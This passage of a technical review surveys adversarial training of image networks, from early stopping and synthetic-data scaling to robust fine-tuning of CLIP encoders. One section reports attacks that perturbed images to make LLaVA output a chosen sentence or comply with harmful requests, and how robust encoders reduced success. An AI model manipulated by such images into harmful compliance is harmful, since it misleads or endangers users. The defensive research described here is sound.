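The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Choosing it by test-set score would bias the reported accuracy slightly upward, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. Their chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the checkpoint that scored best there.

They also tried to prevent the decline by penalising large weights, blanking out a patch of each training image (cutout), or blending pairs of images (mixup). Cutout and mixup worked best, but networks trained to the end with them finished at 51.2% and 50.9% respectively, below the result from stopping early.

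Early stopping also changed how researchers judged progress, because much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training had come from when training stopped. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances errors on clean and attacked images, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% with the same architecture and test attack by stopping ordinary PGD training at its best checkpoint. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

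A short schedule can make it unnecessary to search for the best checkpoint. In the 50-epoch FGSM runs with a rising and falling learning rate, the best weights came at the end of training. Fewer epochs left the network undertrained, while more brought back robust overfitting. In PGD training, extending the same kind of schedule from 200 epochs to 300 made both the best and the final checkpoints worse.

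### More examples or more passes?

Rice and colleagues beat early stopping in one experiment by adding 500,000 photographs from another collection, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. These filled half of each mini-batch. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% without the extra photographs, and they saw no severe robust overfitting. But robust accuracy still swung by almost ten points between epochs, so they had to select a checkpoint.

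In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Using a simple model of the data, they argued that a learner may need many more distinct examples to classify attacked inputs than to classify clean ones.

Suppose each input has d values. In one class, their averages follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Each value also has random noise with standard deviation σ, a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. When d is large, the noise in any single value is much larger than the signal, but the signal becomes clear when all d values are combined.

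One labelled example is typically enough to classify a new clean input correctly if σ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$. The learner uses the example as the weights of a weighted sum. On a new clean input, the signal adds d to the sum in the right direction, while the noise typically contributes only about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is smaller than d when σ is that small.

Now let an attacker change every value by up to ε. The attacker can shift the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. With only one example, the weights are mostly noise and their total size is about σd, so the attack succeeds once εσ exceeds about 1. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. For a fixed budget well below 1, the learner then needs roughly

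$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2 \sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

examples. The requirement grows with the square root of the number of input values, although one example is enough for clean inputs at any size. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, √d is about 55. Photographs are far more complicated than this model, so the number is not a forecast for real networks.

The n in this argument counts distinct examples, because averaging an example with itself leaves its noise unchanged. A real network needs many weight updates to fit its training data, so more passes can help, but they can't add information to the data. This is consistent with the results on CIFAR-10, where the first passes help, the gains shrink, and later passes mostly fit details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones.

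### One pass over synthetic images

If the number of distinct examples limits robustness, one pass over a much larger data set should do better than many passes over a small one. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained a network on 300 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, 100 million from each of three generative models, and showed it each image once, using no original photographs. The network reached 71.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% clean accuracy, outperforming the previous leading method, which had mixed real photographs into its synthetic data.

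So a single epoch can produce a very robust network if the data set is large enough. This epoch used as many examples as 6,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 epochs, or 600 times as many as the ten-epoch PGD-7 schedule.

A fairer test would hold the number of examples seen constant and compare new images with repeated ones. Neither group ran that experiment, so only a rough comparison is possible. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 photographs, or 10 million examples. Their wide network peaked at 56.8% about halfway through and ended at 48.6%. The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results predicts about 63% for a similar network trained once on 10 million different synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested with a stronger PGD attack, but they also used the TRADES method and averaged the weights during training, so new images probably don't explain the whole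 difference.

Strictly avoiding repetition does not seem to matter. Some of the runs behind the formula repeated a few images because the data order was reshuffled whenever a computing job restarted, but their results did not differ notably from those of runs without repeats. The best network from the same work, which set a record in 2024 with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy, was trained on 500 million examples drawn from 300 million synthetic images and the 50,000 original photographs. Training used one photograph for every seven synthetic images, so most synthetic images appeared once or twice, while each photograph appeared about 1,250 times.

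There are two objections to using synthetic data. First, the generative models were trained with repeated passes over the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a single pass over their output still depends on those earlier passes. Second, Pan and Yao warn that with hundreds of millions of synthetic images, the boundary between training data and test data can blur, which may inflate robustness scores. Their benchmark therefore bans outside and synthetic data.

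### How robustness grows with data

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million images each and fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results. One of them predicts the loss on test images, a mixture of the loss on clean and attacked versions:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of different training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The last term, E′, remains however large N and D become. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by their statistical distance from real ones.

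The exponent 0.23 means that data help slowly. Doubling the number of images reduces the second term by 15%, and halving it takes about 20 times as many images. With the fitted constants, a network of 316 million weights and images from the best generator, the formula gives the following robust accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack:

| Images, each seen once | Equivalent CIFAR-10 epochs | Predicted robust accuracy |
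|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 100 | 63% |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 71% |
| Unlimited | – | 79% |
| Unlimited, with an unlimited network | – | 84% |

With images of perfect quality, the limit rises to about 90%, close to the human accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in their study.

Image quality also affects how best to divide extra computation between a larger network and more images. With good images, ten times as much computation is best used on a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. With the worst generator, the best choice was a network more than five times as large and only about twice as many images, because poor images add little. The previous record-holding network was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59%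 accuracy under AutoAttack, a gain of about one point.

These laws describe training on 5 million images or more, so they provide little evidence about one pass over 50,000. At that size, the number of weight updates probably limits robustness as much as the number of images does. Smaller mini-batches would allow more updates and might help, but the scaling experiments did not test this on such small data sets.

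### Web-scale photographs

Real photographs are available in similar numbers on the web. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of web images with captions. Their largest network reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record for robust accuracy.

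According to the published training details, the network processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists DataComp-1B at 1.4 billion images, so the first stage made about 3.7 passes over the collection, which is few but more than a single epoch. The two later stages are as long as 30 and 5 epochs of ImageNet.

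Wang and colleagues saved computation in other ways, by using smaller images and only two or three attack steps in training. An image of 84 by 84 pixels has about a seventh as many pixels as one of 224 by 224. With two steps, 3.7 passes over the data take about 11 forward-and-backward passes per image, the same as one epoch of PGD-10. So most of the total computation came from the number of images and the size of the network.

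*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training to CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. It makes the image network robust from the beginning by attacking the images during CLIP's original training, instead of fine-tuning a finished network. It attacks the images again while LLaVA learns to follow instructions.

Synthetic images have also caught up with the web photographs on ImageNet. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper, reports 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than the photographs gave. Even with a larger supply of images, the loss began to oscillate during training and the network overfitted to the attacks, so the method needed extra measures to control this.

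The main schedules compare as follows. The scores come from different attacks, and AutoAttack is usually the hardest of them.

| Training run | Different images | Examples seen | Passes over the data | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 50,000 | 750,000 | 15 | 45% | PGD-50 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-7 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 | 45% | PGD-50 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-7 | 50,000 | 2 million | 40 | 50.69% | PGD-50 |
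| CIFAR-10, PGD-10, wide network, best checkpoint | 50,000 | about 5 million | about 100 | 56.8% | PGD-10 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-10, wide network, final | 50,000 | 10 million | 200 | 48.6% | PGD-10 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic images only | 300 million | 300 million | 1 | 71.7% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic images and photographs | 300 million | 500 million | about 1.5 (synthetic), 1,250 (photographs) | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
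| ImageNet, web photographs, first stage | 1.4 billion | 5.12 billion | 3.7 | 71.0% after all stages | AutoAttack |

Bartoldson and colleagues count about 7,822 arithmetic operations per weight per training image, compared with the usual figure of 6 per weight per word fragment for language models. The attack and the TRADES loss account for a factor of 9, and most of the rest comes from the design of image networks, which apply each weight at many positions in the picture. By this count, the record CIFAR-10 run, with 366 million weights and 500 million examples, took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. At the speed they assume for an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, a single one would need roughly 40 days, excluding the compute for generating the images. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or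 some 3,000 years on 25,000 such processors.

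## Can a few epochs make an already trained model robust?

Nearly all the runs described so far started from random weights, so the network had to learn to recognise objects and resist attacks at the same time. Adversarial fine-tuning separates these tasks by taking a network already trained to classify in the ordinary way, often a publicly available one, and adding a few epochs of adversarial training.

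### Why a trained start might help

An ordinary trained image network has already learned features, which are patterns its units respond to, such as fur, wheels or a certain texture. These features classify clean images well. If the network's weakness to attack comes from small flaws in them, adversarial training only has to adjust the features, which should take fewer weight updates than learning them from scratch.

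Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) worked out a theoretical version of this idea in *Feature Purification*. They assume that each input combines a few features with random noise:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \text{noise}$$

The features $M_j$ are d directions at right angles to each other, and only a few of the amounts $z_j$ differ from zero in any one input. The correct label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of these amounts. For a network with two layers, ordinary training from random weights then produces hidden units that look roughly like this:

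$$w = M_1 + v, \qquad v = \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_j M_j$$

This unit has learned feature 1, but it has also picked up v, a "dense mixture" that contains a tiny amount of every feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each input contains ten of them in amounts of 1, and each $v_j$ is either 0.01 or −0.01. On a clean input, v adds ten terms of ±0.01 to the unit's sum. These partly cancel and come to about 0.03. An attacker can move the input along v. Since v has length 1, a move of length 0.3, about a tenth of the input's length, changes the unit's sum by 0.3, which is ten times what v adds on a clean input. Many units contain similar mixtures, so one such move affects them all.

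Ordinary training does little to remove v because v has little effect on clean data, but adversarial training removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in their model, training on even a simple one-step attack makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size.

The proof rests on strong assumptions. Photographs are not sums of a few perpendicular features, practical networks have far more than two layers, and the theorem limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation rather than the change to each value. It also does not predict how many epochs a practical network would need. Still, the theory suggests that experiments should show more robust networks when the starting features are better, and hardly any loss of clean accuracy, since v contributes so little on clean inputs.

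### Ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong published an early test in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020). They suspected that long stretches at one learning rate contribute to robust overfitting, so they fine-tuned the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network with six schedules that halved the rate at different intervals. The longer the network spent at each rate, the more robust it became on training images and the less robust on test images. They settled on ten epochs with a "slow start, fast decay" schedule. The rate starts low to preserve what the network has already learned, rises over the first few epochs, and then falls quickly.

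A wide network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then fine-tuned reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. The fine-tuning took 486 minutes. The long PGD-7 recipe took 5,418 minutes and reached 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% under PGD-20.

This comparison overstates the speedup from fine-tuning because the 486 minutes leave out the first 200 epochs. Jeddi and colleagues report about 750 minutes for ordinary training of the same network on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images. Adding that time brings the total to about 1,240 minutes and reduces the speedup from a factor of 11 to a little over 4. The networks also differed in depth, and the only test was PGD-20, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

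The long PGD-7 recipe was also a weak baseline. ATTA, which carries perturbations from one epoch to the next, had reached 50.96% robust accuracy from random weights in 134 minutes. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from a wide network by stopping PGD training early, though they tested with ten attack steps instead of twenty. Fine-tuning had about two points more clean accuracy than either, but no clear advantage in robustness. The experiments also didn't include a ten-epoch run from random weights with the same schedule, so we can't tell how much the trained start contributed.

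The ImageNet results are more informative because every method used the same architecture, a ResNet-50. The budget was 2/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.04% | 0.13% | – |
| PGD training from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 |
| Free training | 64.5% | 43.5% | 52 |
| Random-start FGSM | 61.0% | 43.5% | 12 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary start | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 |
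| Fine-tuning, start from web-scale training | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 |

Fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network gave the lowest robust accuracy of the five adversarial methods and the highest clean accuracy. The network in the last row had first trained on about a billion additional images. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet alone gave 7.5 points more robust accuracy and 5 points more clean accuracy than fine-tuning the ordinary network. This fits the prediction that better features make a better starting point. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where adding half a million images to the ordinary training raised robust accuracy by only 1.1 points.

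The prediction about clean accuracy held up less well. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from about 82% to 68.15%, while robust accuracy reached 23.29%.

### CLIP in two epochs

Fine-tuning is most attractive when the original training was too expensive to repeat. The main example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Its image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for text. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the embedding closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification when CLIP was never specifically trained to tell those classes apart. LLaVA and many other systems that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder, so a robust encoder could protect them all.

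Mao and colleagues introduced the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, TeCoA, in 2023. It applies the usual objective to CLIP's own classifier. Write φ for the image encoder and $t_k$ for the text embedding of class k. For each image, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_k)}}$$

and training then lowers this loss. The cosine compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

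Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two problems with TeCoA. It adapts the encoder to the class names of one data set, usually ImageNet, and can distort the embeddings that other tasks need. It also leaves the length of the embedding free to drift, although systems such as LLaVA use the length too. Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor texts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

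Here $\phi_0$ is the fixed original encoder. The attacker pushes the embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training pulls it back. If this distance were zero, the new encoder would match the old one on clean images, and no permitted perturbation would change its output. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if an image's embedding moves by a distance $D$, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most $2D / \|\phi_0(x)\|$.

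The large version of CLIP was fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA for two epochs on ImageNet, using PGD-10. After training at 4/255, FARE kept clean embeddings much closer to the original model's, with an average squared shift of 47.6, compared with 292.7 for TeCoA.

The FARE paper estimates that its fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training, and counting passes gives a similar figure. Two epochs over 1.28 million images, at 11 passes per image, come to 28 million passes. CLIP's training made 32 epochs over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes, which puts the share at 0.22%. This count leaves out CLIP's text encoder and FARE's extra run of the original encoder, which are both small. The percentage is low largely because CLIP's training was so long. A few epochs on a large data set can still be a fairly long run. With mini-batches of 128, two epochs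 on ImageNet make 20,000 weight updates, about 51 times as many as one epoch on CIFAR-10.

### What the robust encoder does for LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Each score below is the average of two captioning and two question-answering tests. The scores are not percentages, because captioning scores can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
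|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA lost 11 points on clean images and gained 25 under attack. The attack still removed about 60% of its clean score.

The encoder was much better at stopping an attacker from making the model give a specific answer. Schlarmann and colleagues searched for perturbations that would make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using 10,000 attack steps per image. The attack succeeded in all 150 attempts at each budget with the original encoder, and never with either encoder trained at 4/255. It succeeded in 2% to 3% of attempts against the encoders trained at 2/255 when the attack budget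 was 4/255.

They also tried images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. At 64/255, the numbers rose to 36 and 23. With FARE and no attack, it complied with 13. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that this test is preliminary and may overstate the protection.

### The losses on clean images

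Fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy much more on some data sets than on others. On 13 data sets not used in the fine-tuning, mean clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with FARE at 4/255 and to 54.2% with TeCoA. FARE's accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.7%. On EuroSAT, where the task is to identify the type of land in satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above the 10% that guessing would give. TeCoA cut accuracy on car models from 77.9% to 37.9%, but slightly raised it on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training.

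The robust averages need similar care. At 4/255, FARE averaged 32.4% and TeCoA 31.9% across 13 tests, but one of those tests has only two classes, tissue with and without tumour. FARE got 50.0% on that test with clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is no better than guessing. Without it, both methods average about 31%.

LLaVA also became less reliable on clean images. On a test of whether it reports objects that are not in the picture, its score (for encoders trained at 4/255) fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA. Its accuracy on science questions with images fell less, from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE and to 59.9% with TeCoA.

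These losses are larger than the purification theory suggests. One possible reason is that a real encoder relies on fine detail that an attacker can also change, so training removes useful information along with the flaws. With both methods, the largest losses were on satellite images and flower species, where fine detail probably matters, but Schlarmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

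### Learning rate and attack steps in a short run

Schlarmann and colleagues chose their settings on a smaller version of CLIP, trained with FARE at 4/255. They compared two learning rates:

| Learning rate | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other data sets, clean | Other data sets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 51.1% | 14.8% | 48.6% | 21.9% |
| 0.0001 | 51.7% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 23.8% |

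The higher learning rate gave more robustness, mainly on ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy on other datasets by four points. The lower rate was chosen to preserve CLIP's general abilities. The learning rate mostly determines whether a short run from scratch makes enough progress, but in fine-tuning it also determines how much of the original model's ability is kept.

Schlarmann and colleagues' reason for using ten attack steps is less well supported. Earlier work had found two or three steps sufficient when training on ImageNet for 300 epochs, but they thought a short run might need more steps to compensate. They used ten without testing other numbers.

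One comparison bears on this indirectly. The original TeCoA encoder had trained for ten epochs with two attack steps, or 30 passes per image. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their own for two epochs with ten steps, or 22 passes, at the same budget of 1/255. Theirs did much better on ImageNet, with 70.3% clean and 53.2% robust accuracy against 54.6% and 35.8%. On other data sets, clean accuracy was about three points higher and robust accuracy was the same, at 38.2%. So a strong attack for two epochs can at least match a weak one for ten. But other settings differed too, and the comparison can't separate their effects. (The table's caption mentions one epoch, but the table itself and the text give two.)

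### Newer methods for CLIP

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, tracked clean accuracy during FARE training and found that it dropped sharply near the beginning, especially at large budgets. This is a particular problem in a short run, which has little time to recover. Their method, LORE, therefore adds a limit on how far clean embeddings may move:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\, \|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

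A small second network sets a penalty for each image. For each mini-batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Run PGD to find the perturbations that push the embeddings furthest from the original clean ones.
2. Update the encoder several times on these same perturbations, adding the penalty for movement of the clean embeddings.
3. Update the second network once, so that the penalty grows where an image exceeds the limit and shrinks where it does not.

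The limit guarantees that the cosine between an image and any text changes by at most 2√ρ. This bound is loose, since ρ = 0.1 allows a change of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. In practice LORE worked better than the bound implies. After two epochs at 4/255, it beat FARE by 5.5 points on clean images and by 4 to 5 points under attack. It also worked on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. On the smaller DINOv2 model, after training at 8/255, clean ImageNet accuracy was 75.1% with LORE and 55.1% with FARE.

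Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, changed the training data instead. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million captioned web images, similar to CLIP's original data. The attack perturbs all the images in a mini-batch together to make them hard to match with their captions, and the encoder learns to match them anyway. The full version adds penalties that keep the attacked images' embeddings and outputs close to those of the clean images and of the original encoder.

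Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 images without adversarial attacks. Average clean accuracy on other data sets fell from 62.03% to 60.46% when the images were ImageNet photographs, but stayed at about 62% when they were web images. Narrow training data alone can therefore lower clean accuracy by a point or two. TeCoA lost more than ten points in the same study, so most of its loss must have another cause.

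The table gives average accuracy on data sets outside the fine-tuning. Only rows with the same original accuracy come from the same study.

| Method | Training data | Epochs | Training attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, large encoder | ImageNet | 2 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 73.1% to 54.2% | 31.9% at 4/255 |
| FARE, large encoder | ImageNet | 2 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 73.1% to 61.1% | 32.4% at 4/255 |
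| FARE, small encoder | ImageNet | 2 | PGD, 4/255 | 64.0% to 44.7% | 18.2% at 4/255 |
| LORE, small encoder | ImageNet | 2 | PGD, 4/255 | 64.0% to 50.2% | 22.5% at 4/255 |
| TeCoA, small encoder | ImageNet | 10 or more | PGD-2, 1/255 | 62.0% to 51.4% | 32.2% at 1/255 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | Web images | 10 or more | PGD-2, 1/255 | 62.0% to 55.8% | 37.7% at 1/255 |

AdvFLYP trained until ten epochs had passed without improvement, so its schedule is not strictly short. Its robustness also depends heavily on the perturbation size. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, four times the size used in training, accuracy was only about 4%.

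### One epoch on ImageNet

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), provides the most direct evidence on single-epoch training. Because their computing resources were limited, they fine-tuned for one epoch with every method in their ImageNet comparison. They used the small CLIP encoder, two attack steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

The paper's own method, SAFT, addresses a weakness in how TeCoA builds its attacks. An image altered to look less like "a photo of a dog" may still match a fuller description of a dog. SAFT therefore alters images to lower their average similarity to five descriptions of the class, written by a language model. SAFT-L derives the descriptions from the class name alone, while SAFT-M also uses example images. The comparison also includes PMG-AFT, which keeps the encoder's outputs close to the original model's,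 and TGA-ZSR, which does the same for the parts of the image that the model attends to.

| Method, one epoch | Clean accuracy, 15 other data sets | Robust accuracy, 15 other data sets | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Robust accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.5% | 7.9% | 67.4% | 3.8% |
| TeCoA | 53.6% | 31.3% | 52.4% | 28.6% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 30.9% | 54.9% | 26.0% |
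| PMG-AFT | 55.0% | 32.8% | 49.4% | 29.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 62.4% | 29.0% | 63.4% | 30.3% |
| SAFT-L | 63.1% | 30.8% | 63.4% | 30.8% |
| SAFT-M | 63.7% | 31.7% | 64.0% | 32.4% |

A single epoch raised robust accuracy on unfamiliar data sets by 21 to 25 points. It took three passes per image, or 3.8 million in total, about 0.03% of CLIP's original training. One epoch on ImageNet would take about three hours with TeCoA and four with SAFT at the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured on an A100 graphics processor.

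It is harder to say what a second or a tenth epoch would add, because nobody seems to have trained one method for one, two and ten epochs with everything else fixed. Comparing across papers does not help much. For FARE on the small encoder at 1/255, Schlarmann and colleagues report 38.0% robust accuracy after two epochs with ten attack steps, Zhang and colleagues report 30.9% after one epoch with two steps, and Xing and colleagues report 21.0% after a longer run with two steps. The data sets, learning rates and test attacks also differed, and together these differences matter more than the number of epochs.

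Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned with each method for ten epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which allows a rough comparison of new and repeated images. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 small images, so ten epochs cover a million examples, close to the 1.28 million in one epoch of ImageNet. With one epoch on ImageNet instead of ten on Tiny-ImageNet, TeCoA's clean accuracy rose from 43.1% to 53.6% and its robust accuracy from 26.0% to 31.3%. FARE's robust accuracy rose from 17.9% to 30.9%, while its clean accuracy barely changed. SAFT-L's clean accuracy rose, but its robust accuracy fell from 35.4% to 30.8%. ImageNet's photographs are also larger and more varied, so the number of distinct images is only one possible reason for the gains.

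TGA-ZSR and SAFT have high clean accuracy after one epoch, which would be remarkable if their robustness were real. Zhang and colleagues tested the one-epoch encoders only with PGD-100, and even ordinary fine-tuning kept 7.9% accuracy under that attack. Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack. SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR's loss, so it may share this weakness.

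Zhang and colleagues tested their ten-epoch Tiny-ImageNet encoders with AutoAttack, and accuracy was 28.9% for TGA-ZSR and 30.1% for SAFT-L. However, TGA-ZSR's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet itself was slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. The one-epoch scores for TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT are more likely to be reliable, because each method lost at most two points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack in Xing and colleagues' tests.

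## Why can robustness vanish in the middle of training?

A network can do well in single-step adversarial training for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness within one. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. The network stops resisting multi-step attacks such as PGD but still resists the one-step attack it trains on, so the failure doesn't show up in an ordinary training log. Researchers largely agree on how the network has changed by then but disagree about what triggers the change. The trigger matters because it affects whether a short schedule prevents the problem or just ends before it appears.

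### What the training log shows

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

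Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the same kind of training on a finer scale and saved the network every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. These are the measurements on either side of it in one run:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
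| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks push the image in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. With even more frequent measurements, Pan found that this cosine starts to fall 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy does. This drop is the only warning, and logging once per epoch is too infrequent to show it. Testing with three-step PGD does not reveal the collapse at all. Accuracy against it rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network, which is a case of gradient masking.

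The collapse affects some images earlier than others. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These early images tended to be ones that the network had classified by a narrow margin before the collapse. In a second training run, images became vulnerable in a similar order.

A network can also recover from a collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy every ten batches near the end of two 30-epoch runs with random-start FGSM. One run collapsed permanently around epoch 26. The other also collapsed but recovered within a few batches, so measurements at the end of each epoch didn't show it. A few batches of PGD training also restored a collapsed network's robustness. So a collapse doesn't seem to erase what the network has learned about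 robustness, at least not immediately.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM's single full-size step is the best possible attack if the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, because the gradient is then the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x),\ \nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

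Here η is random noise, with each component between −ε and ε, and the average is over images and noise. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere within the budget, and about 0 if a little noise rotates it by 90 degrees. In their run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch as the collapse. From then on, the gradient FGSM computed at the original image was almost useless for finding damaging changes.

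To see how a network gets into this state, they trained a very small one, with a single layer of four filters, at 10/255. Its robustness collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours and so amplifies fine noise. The filter affects the gradient only at patches where its output is positive. On clean images, the output was negative almost everywhere, but faint noise made it positive at nearly half of the patches.

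A made-up example shows why this lowers the alignment so much. Suppose the filter is active at 2 of 100 equally weighted patches in the clean image and at 50 in the noisy one, with 1 patch in common. The cosine between the two gradients is then 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter's weights to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

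This account also explains why FGSM training works at first. Gradient alignment starts high, and only training can lower it. A residual network with random starting weights has an alignment of about 0.85, and very wide one-layer networks provably start at 0.5 or more, whatever the perturbation budget.

The same experiments cast doubt on Wong and colleagues' earlier explanation that plain FGSM fails because it trains only on perturbations at the edge of the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 training but pushed every component of every perturbation out to +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training, so training only on perturbations at the edge does no harm if the attack finds good ones.

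They argued that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with a 7/255 step and early stopping reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% for random-start FGSM. But length can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) left out the clipping after a random start. This made perturbations longer than plain FGSM's, yet training stayed stable at budgets up to 11/255 instead of 8/255.

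### GradAlign

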